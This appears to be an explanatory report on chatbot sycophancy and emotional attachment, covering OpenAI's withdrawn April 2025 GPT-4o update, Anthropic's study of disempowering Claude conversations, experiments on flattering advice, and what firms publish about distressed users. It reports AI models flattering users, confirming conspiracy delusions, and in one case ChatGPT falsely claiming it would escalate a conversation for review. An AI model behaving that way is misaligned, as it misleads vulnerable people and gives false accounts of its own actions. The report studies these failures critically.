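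De Freitas and colleagues compared this with OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

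The timing makes it likely that the updates caused the change in mood. In an earlier version of the research, De Freitas and colleagues reported that negative Replika posts rose from 23 to 141 a day and positive ones from 24 to 60. They found no similar rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. But the figures count posts rather than users, so unhappy users may have posted repeatedly while contented ones stayed silent. People who write about Replika on Reddit are also probably more attached to it than most users.

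Surveys suggest that some users are very strongly attached to their chatbots. Among 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, the average user felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses, and the average was 64 out of 100 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more. Replika's chief executive helped to recruit this group through the company's own channels, which probably attracted its keenest users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that regular ChatGPT users in a similar study felt less close to the assistant than to any of the people they rated.

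People grieve for friends and pets that made their lives better, so grief over losing an AI companion doesn't show that it was bad for them. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can bring a sense of security and support. Complaints after losing access don't always indicate dependence either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes spikes in negative Reddit posts when Character.AI went down, in which some users reported symptoms of withdrawal, but people complain when any service they use stops working.

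The prospect of grief could also keep people using a companion that no longer comforts them much, because leaving would hurt more than staying. Firms could make leaving easier, but Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. Researchers haven't measured how many users stay for this reason. They could start by asking long-term users whether they would choose their companion now if they had never met it.

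## What happens when user approval steers training and launches?

When firms use approval ratings to train a chatbot and choose which version to release, they can end up with one that flatters people and encourages bad decisions. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for this reason in April 2025. Researchers later found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. In experiments, people have rated flattering advice highly even when it made them less willing to apologise. But people don't always prefer the most flattering chatbot, so a firm that pursues approval won't necessarily keep making its product more sycophantic.

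### How thumbs ratings helped to make ChatGPT sycophantic

OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into an update. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

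An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the primary signal scores a balanced reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, the total reward for each reply is:

(1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

| Weight on thumbs | Balanced reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
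|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Balanced |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Balanced |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

If two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, engineers who test each change alone will see the balanced reply win, but the flattering reply wins when both changes are in place. Reinforcement learning repeats this comparison over a huge number of replies, so even a small lead can change how the model usually talks. OpenAI gives no actual weights and calls its explanation an early assessment.

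Thumbs data are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who asks whether to quit their job and is told it's a brave idea can click thumbs-up at once, and may not find out for months whether quitting was a mistake. That click counts the same in the reward signal as one for a correct answer about tax.

### Why OpenAI launched the update

Before launch, OpenAI ran the update through offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company's safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests that could influence the launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

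The only warning came from staff who chatted with the model before release, some of whom said it felt slightly off. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite these impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

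Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and one that staff called "HH" stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

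OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and validated users too much, but the company released it anyway. According to the newspaper, engineers later concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the New York Times disagree most clearly about how much warning the company had. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Even so, the channel suggests that the team had noticed a more specific problem than a model that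 felt "slightly off".

The accounts also describe the restored version differently. OpenAI said it gave more balanced replies. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a version from late March, called "GG", which was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, but restoring it didn't end the sycophancy.

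The newspaper's reporting on return rates mostly adds detail to OpenAI's account, since a daily return rate is one of the "usage patterns" that OpenAI says it looks at in A/B tests. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the launch as an honest misreading of the data, and some of the newspaper's anonymous sources may have opposed the launch at the time. Neither account gives the size of HH's lead.

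Users liked HH in the tests and then complained loudly about it. This could happen because an A/B test counts the preferences of everyone in it, while the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Flattery may also be pleasant in one reply but tiresome after a weekend. Neither account reports that usage fell, so complaints and staff judgement probably counted for more in the decision to withdraw HH than in the decision to launch it.

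Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to hospital. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but journalists looking for such cases can't establish how common they are or what would have happened without the chatbot. Most of the cases probably involved versions other than HH, which was available for only a few days.

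### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations. These commitments didn't include removing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training.

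Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, as validating users less and challenging delusional thinking more. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, although OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

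In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version, which some users found cold, wasn't connecting with users. He also said that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. His message, headed "Code Orange", linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

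The 5% target isn't evidence that OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering again, because a firm can also attract users with faster replies or new features. But a count of daily users can't show whether growth came from these improvements or from flattery, so OpenAI would need to give its new sycophancy tests priority over the numbers when the two conflict. In May it had promised to do this, after a launch in which it had followed the numbers over its staff's judgment.

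### What the Claude study measured

The ChatGPT update was a single failure at one firm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often Claude goes along with users in ways that could harm them, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which supplied the data.

The researchers consider a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They usually couldn't tell from a conversation whether this had happened, so they measured its potential. They looked for three kinds:

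- Reality distortion potential: Claude could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that a neighbour is spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person and accepting the answer.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, for example by sending a partner a break-up message that Claude wrote.

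One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table uses the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
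| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating one level off could label a "severe" case "moderate". The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Still, the severe category does seem to capture serious problems. In one group of conversations, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" while agreeing that family members or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user.

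Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, while outright invention was rare. Users usually invited these responses with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back. A reward signal based on thumbs-up clicks could encourage chatbots to supply the agreement users ask for.

### How users rated the flagged conversations

To see whether users approved of such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. For all three kinds of potential, the approval rate was higher among conversations rated moderate or severe. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise simply because users rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about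 software.

The higher approval rate of flagged conversations could partly come from timing. These conversations became more common over the period, while overall approval rose from about 76% in the first month to 84% in the last. If they were twice as common from June 2025 as before, timing alone would put their approval about 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate, so it could explain only a very small gap.

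A bigger weakness is that most users never leave a rating. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 4% of satisfied users and 1.5% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The firm would receive 24 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80%, although only 60% of users were satisfied. If emotional conversations made satisfied users more inclined to leave a rating, so that 5% of them did, approval would rise to 83% without anyone being more satisfied. The higher approval of flagged conversations could therefore reflect who leaves ratings as well as what people like.

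The researchers also couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different reply. A user who approved of Claude's verdict on her boyfriend might have approved just as much of a reply that asked what she wanted from the relationship. Still, flagged conversations didn't have lower ratings than average, as they should have if people disliked having their judgement replaced. A firm that trains on these ratings has little reason to expect them to discourage replies that replace users' judgement.

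### When users acted on the advice

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Users described acting on a false belief, or said they regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 of the December conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

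Approval fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. This suggests that people can like advice at first and dislike it after living with the result. But the researchers often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret. Someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings partly follow from how the researchers chose the conversations. The ratings don't show that most people who act on Claude's advice come to regret it. The result for value judgements probably comes from few cases, since the researchers found none in the 1.5 million December conversations.

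Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it were the exception, because they still approved of their conversations more often than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most went on believing. People who don't know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to give it a bad rating. A firm could wait a month before asking these users for ratings and still get the same ratings, so it would have to check the chatbot's claims another way.

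### Would a preference model penalise these replies?

Because firms don't usually train on raw clicks alone, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations with Claude's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude produced 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged which ones supported disempowerment.

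The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which meant taking N of the replies and keeping the one that the preference model scored highest. Taking more replies gives the preference model more influence, which roughly imitates training harder on its scores. They compared the result with two artificial models, one that always avoided disempowering replies when it could and one that always chose them.

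If a fraction p of the replies to a prompt are disempowering, a preference model that always avoids them selects one from N replies only when all N are disempowering, which happens with probability p^N. A preference model that always favors them selects one whenever at least one of the N is disempowering, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one half and N is four, the probabilities are about 6% and 94%. A preference model that ignored disempowerment would select a disempowering reply 50% of the time.

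Giving the real preference model more influence barely changed the share of disempowering replies, much as if the model ignored disempowerment. This is better than the thumbs ratings might suggest, perhaps because the model also learned to score honest, harmless replies higher. But the effect was small, so training on the model's scores wouldn't reliably remove disempowering replies. The test used artificial prompts chosen to cause trouble, so it can't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

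The paper's examples also suggest that the preference model may not always have been wrong. In one, a tired user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. has a report due and asks the chatbot to decide what to do. One reply tells the user to eat, take a short break and work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model gave the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If the scores follow the textbook formula, a person would choose the first reply about 73% of the time, and many people would consider that the right choice.

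### Do users simply want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high approval could reflect a strong desire to defer. People regularly defer to doctors and mechanics, often sensibly, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who struggles to write difficult emails may decide, after some thought, that Claude should write them. On this view, the users' ratings are right, and a firm that made its chatbot return every decision to them would be imposing its own idea of independence.

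This is a good objection to treating every flagged conversation as a harm. When the researchers reviewed the ratings, they found cases where the judging model treated identical advice differently because one reply added something like "you know best". Most users in Anthropic's later survey also said that using AI was a considered choice. But people can defer because they have nobody else to ask. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

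The objection is much weaker for false beliefs. Someone who asks whether their neighbour is spying on them wants to know the truth, and they can't knowingly agree to a reply that misleads them. For decisions and value judgements, it matters whether people would still approve of having deferred to the chatbot once they know how things turned out. Thumbs ratings can't show this, but researchers could ask the same users a few weeks later. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and randomised trials.

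### Training against a written standard

Anthropic has since tried to reduce sycophancy by training Claude on something other than user approval. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back as when they didn't, and they pushed back most often about relationships.

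Anthropic built artificial relationship scenarios based on the kinds of pushback that had swayed Claude. For each one, Claude wrote two replies, and a separate copy graded them against Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. This part of the training used no thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic then tested the new model, Opus 4.7, on the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Its sycophancy rate on relationship questions was half that of Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

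This suggests a firm can reduce sycophancy when it trains and tests for it directly. But many things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Claude models also did the grading during training and measured sycophancy in the original conversations, so they could have missed the same problems both times. Anthropic doesn't report whether users liked the less sycophantic replies, or whether those replies led to better decisions.

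### What flattering advice does to people

Experiments can show whether flattery causes both high ratings and worse outcomes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do or one that disapproved. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

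| Outcome | Flattering chatbot compared with critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.49 points lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 0.46 points higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 0.61 points higher |

A firm running an A/B test would see the better ratings, but not that users had become less willing to apologise. That isn't always a bad outcome, since in a real conflict the user may have done nothing wrong. But the result was similar in two other experiments, in which a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in situations where Reddit users had judged the person to be at fault. These effects didn't depend on whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human.

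Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of people who received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than ticking a box, but the researchers didn't follow up to see whether people reconciled. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic.

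Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. The researchers, from Oxford, Stanford and the UK's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

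People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. Both groups spent about as much time with other people, so a loss of social time doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that when a chatbot is so readily understanding, friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. Consistent with this, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points in the neutral group, but by only 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

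The drop in social satisfaction needs replicating because it was a secondary result that the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on how people felt in general or how understood they felt by others. The researchers tracked social satisfaction during the three weeks, but the group without a chatbot answered questions only at the start and end. The trial therefore can't show whether people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

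In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic style, well above the third expected by chance. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A firm that gave everyone the most popular style would also give it to the 45% who preferred another.

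### When people don't want more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), two economists from Carnegie Mellon, found a more encouraging pattern in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and which policies to support. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their final choice.

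The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together than no chat did. It also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Apparently it gave people enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted it would push people further apart.

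When the economists told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, it lost much of this moderating effect, though participants' choices were still no more extreme than without a chat. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. A firm choosing between the two versions by these ratings would have picked the less sycophantic one.

The studies made different comparisons, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the experiments on personal advice. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with neutral and challenging ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one. People may like some flattery but find too much of it annoying or useless. That would fit the public reaction to HH but not its success in OpenAI's A/B tests. The subject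 may matter too, because someone deciding how to invest has more use for a counterargument than someone who wants support after a fight with their sister.

Competition for users may not push firms to make chatbots ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. However, the test covered only the start of conversations about decisions such as investments. Anthropic found Claude most sycophantic on personal subjects and when users pushed back.

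## What do AI firms publish about their users, and what do they keep back?

AI firms publish a lot about what people ask chatbots but very little about how those people fare afterwards. The figures on what people ask depend heavily on what a firm chooses to count. OpenAI has reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships or personal reflection, while an internal OpenAI document puts life advice at about 15% of conversations. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things at different dates. The same is true of two figures Anthropic has published about Claude.

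| Share | What the firm counted | Unit | Period | Did the firm publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | ChatGPT: relationships and personal reflection | Messages | To mid-2025 | Yes |
| About 15% | ChatGPT: life advice | Conversations | Unknown (reported November 2026) | No |
| 2.9% | Claude: emotional conversations | Conversations | April 2025 | Yes |
| About 6% | Claude: personal guidance | Conversations, one per user | March and April 2026 | Yes |

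### Personal use of ChatGPT

The 1.9% comes from a September 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. Deming (2025), in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane…*, explains that GPT-5 sorted single messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Each message could have only one topic. Relationships and personal reflection shared a topic, while health and self-care, how-to advice and text editing came under other topics. A request to soften a message to an ex-husband may therefore have been counted as editing, and a question about how to sleep after a break-up as health.

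Deming sensibly classified individual messages rather than whole conversations, because many people keep one long-running conversation that jumps between subjects, and a single label wouldn't describe it well.

The finding that 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice became public through a New York Times article on 29 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, reports that an OpenAI employee shared the internal document with the newspaper. Nearly half of the life-advice conversations, or about 7% of all conversations, concerned relationships or other interpersonal problems. Faisal mixes up two studies of Claude in the same article, but Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same two shares for ChatGPT. Faisal doesn't say what OpenAI counted as life advice or when it took the sample.

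The same behaviour can produce a low figure and a high one. Suppose 20 people have 100 conversations of ten messages each. Six of the people ask for relationship advice, in seven of the conversations. A classifier labels three messages in each of those seven as being about relationships, and puts the rest under editing, health or how-to advice.

| What the firm counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
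| People who asked for relationship advice | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Conversations that included it | 7 of 100 | 7% |
| Messages labelled as relationships | 21 of 1,000 | 2.1% |

All three shares are accurate. Working out how many people a chatbot's relationship advice might affect requires the first share, which neither the working paper nor the leaked document seems to provide.

Growth in personal use may also explain some of the gap between 1.9% and 15%. Deming reports that personal messages grew eightfold in the year to mid-2025, while work messages grew 3.4-fold. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that people increasingly relied on chatbots for subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI might therefore get more than 1.9% today with the same method, but these sources don't show how much more.

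The way a firm samples messages also affects the shares it reports. For the 2025 paper, OpenAI picked conversations at random and then one message from each. For its newer public dataset, it picks from all messages, and OpenAI's *Data download* acknowledges that this changes some of the shares. If people had 95 conversations of four messages each about everyday tasks and five of 40 messages each about relationships, the first method would put relationships at 5% and the second at 34%. The second method gives a higher figure for personal conversations whenever they run longer than others. Gizmodo's report on the paper asked whether people who use ChatGPT for personal conversations send more messages.

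The same research also supports a much higher figure than 1.9%. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, calls self-expression "niche" but also says that 11% of usage is "Expressing", which usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. The 11% is based on what the user is trying to do, while the 1.9% is based on the subject. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an independent study with the same title as the working paper, analysed conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that expressive conversations had grown to a fifth or more of use. It defined these differently, as conversations in which people attach a personal disclosure to a concrete request. It also warns that a fixed list of topics puts needs such as health, religion and self-reflection under generic categories.

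Other people tend to drop these distinctions when they repeat the figures. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites the 1.9% as proof that AI becoming our therapist and companion is a "myth". Deming made the narrower point that therapy and companionship aren't the top use of ChatGPT, and his data support it convincingly. But people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025 (Harvard Gazette, 2025), and 1.9% of that is about 49 million.

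The working paper also left out minors. The newer dataset leaves out people who say they are under 18, people who opted out of sharing their messages for training, and deleted conversations. People might well be more likely to delete a conversation about their marriage than one about a spreadsheet. OpenAI did not release its first report on teenagers' use until October 2026, as Chakarian (2026) notes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

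### Personal use of Claude

Anthropic's figures of 2.9% in 2025 and about 6% in 2026 can't show that emotional use of Claude doubled in a year, because Anthropic changed the definition. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted conversations in which people had an emotional or psychological need, such as for coaching, counselling, interpersonal advice, company or romantic role-play. In 2026, Anthropic counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A lonely person who just wanted to chat would count only under the 2025 definition, and someone who asked which debt to pay off first would probably count only under the 2026 one.

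More than half of the guidance conversations in 2026 concerned health (27%) or careers (26%). Relationships made up 12%, or about 0.7% of all the conversations sampled, a tenth of the roughly 7% implied by the leaked ChatGPT document. Part of the difference may be real, since people use Claude mostly for work, but OpenAI may also have counted more kinds of conversation.

Anthropic also changed its unit of analysis between the two studies. The 2025 study used every conversation in a random sample of about 4.5 million. The 2026 study began with a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. This stops heavy users from dominating the result, but it can raise the share of personal conversations if the heaviest users mostly write code. The change probably didn't matter much here, because even if users had sought guidance in none of the 361,000 discarded conversations,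 guidance conversations would have made up 3.8% of the original million.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes the first study's method in unusual detail, including the classifier's instructions. In a set of 100 conversations, Claude's labels for conversation type matched human raters' labels 84.3% of the time. That is reasonable for such a fuzzy category, but small errors matter when a category is rare. If a classifier wrongly included 1% of ordinary conversations, a true share of 2.9% would be measured as about 3.9%. Anthropic also found that its categories missed 14% of the conversations that Claude labeled emotionally significant. Many of these concerned medical information, dreams or poetry, which the company had deliberately excluded.

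### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that count people as well as messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of possible distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had given:

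| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Counting users rather than messages makes a large difference here too, since emotional attachment appears five times as common among users. The two suicide figures aren't quite comparable, because the user figure covers only explicit signs while the message figure includes implicit ones. The rows also overlap, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million people.

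OpenAI warns that these are early estimates and that detecting rare conditions produces false alarms. Suppose 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds 400 of them but wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the others, or about 300 people. The firm would report 700 people, or 0.07%, but 43% of them would be false alarms, and it would have missed 100 real cases. OpenAI doesn't give the error rates needed to correct its figures, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

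The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some of those 1.2 million may have received useful help. At the same rates, ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 840,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania each week and 1.8 million showing signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI has since changed its models, and its users may have changed too.

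OpenAI published the estimates alongside an improvement to its model. It estimated that replies in these areas fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often than before. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. This is good evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved. But OpenAI didn't report what happened to the users, so nobody outside the company knows whether fewer of them came to harm.

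### Companion firms, lawsuits and leaks

Companion firms don't appear to have published anything comparable. Replika has helped academics recruit its users, but most of what outsiders know about Character.AI users comes from surveys and donated chats. Nearly all the users who donated chats to the Stanford researchers had used Character.AI for companionship at least once, whereas companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations on Claude. The first figure counts users and the second counts conversations, but the products also differ, and Anthropic warns that platforms built for companionship may see very different patterns. The low shares that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are therefore weak evidence about how people use Replika or Character.AI.

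Lawsuits have made some individual conversations public. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the court papers included messages between him and its chatbots. The firm agreed to settle in January 2026, which means that no jury in this case will examine its internal records in public. Chat logs from one case can't show how often a chatbot wrote similar things to other people.

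*Raine v. OpenAI* gives a better idea of what firms can measure. The parents of a 16-year-old filed the suit in August 2025 after his suicide. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If that number is right, the company had a record of one user's risk building up over months, which is much more detailed than its published percentages.

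Allan Brooks, who came to believe with ChatGPT's encouragement that the world's fate was in his hands, gave his transcripts to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that when he later ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that the company could have detected the problem, though it doesn't show that anyone there saw a warning. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation for review.

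Firms may also know less about their users than outsiders assume. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searched through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Leaks have revealed more about what staff think of the product. Faisal reports that OpenAI's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and warned that it could escalate users' emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?" OpenAI told the New York Times that it was working with mental health experts on a test for such questions. Anthropic published its own findings on Claude's sycophancy about relationships, so firms can disclose such problems without a leak.

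A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors, according to The Decoder. This may mean only that people with a question can ask a friend or a chatbot, and it doesn't show that OpenAI set out to displace friendships. But OpenAI's published usage data don't cover whether ChatGPT replaces time with people, even though someone at the company had thought about it.

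### How a conflict of interest can act

A firm with a stake in the result can influence the evidence without falsifying anything, most easily by choosing which questions to ask. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes data that OpenAI released in October 2026 on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. OpenAI's 2025 list of topics had only one entry for relationships and personal reflection. OpenAI says it publishes usage data partly because "public debate can be driven by isolated anecdotes". That is a fair reason, but it applies at least as strongly to data on dependence and loneliness, where outsiders have few regular figures and have to rely on court cases and newspaper stories.

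Anthropic's 2025 study has similar gaps. It didn't examine extreme use or the reinforcement of delusions, and it didn't follow individual users, which the company says makes emotional dependence hard to study. The appendix reports no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any emotional category. A random sample will usually catch only one or two of a person's conversations even if they talk to Claude every night, so this figure doesn't measure how often people come back. Anthropic acknowledges that heavy users could still exist.

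Firms also control who sees the data. Outsiders cannot reclassify the conversations behind the 1.9% using a broader definition of personal advice to see whether the share rises to 7%. OpenAI sorted the messages with automated tools, so nobody there needed to read them. The same tools could apply an outsider's definition just as easily.

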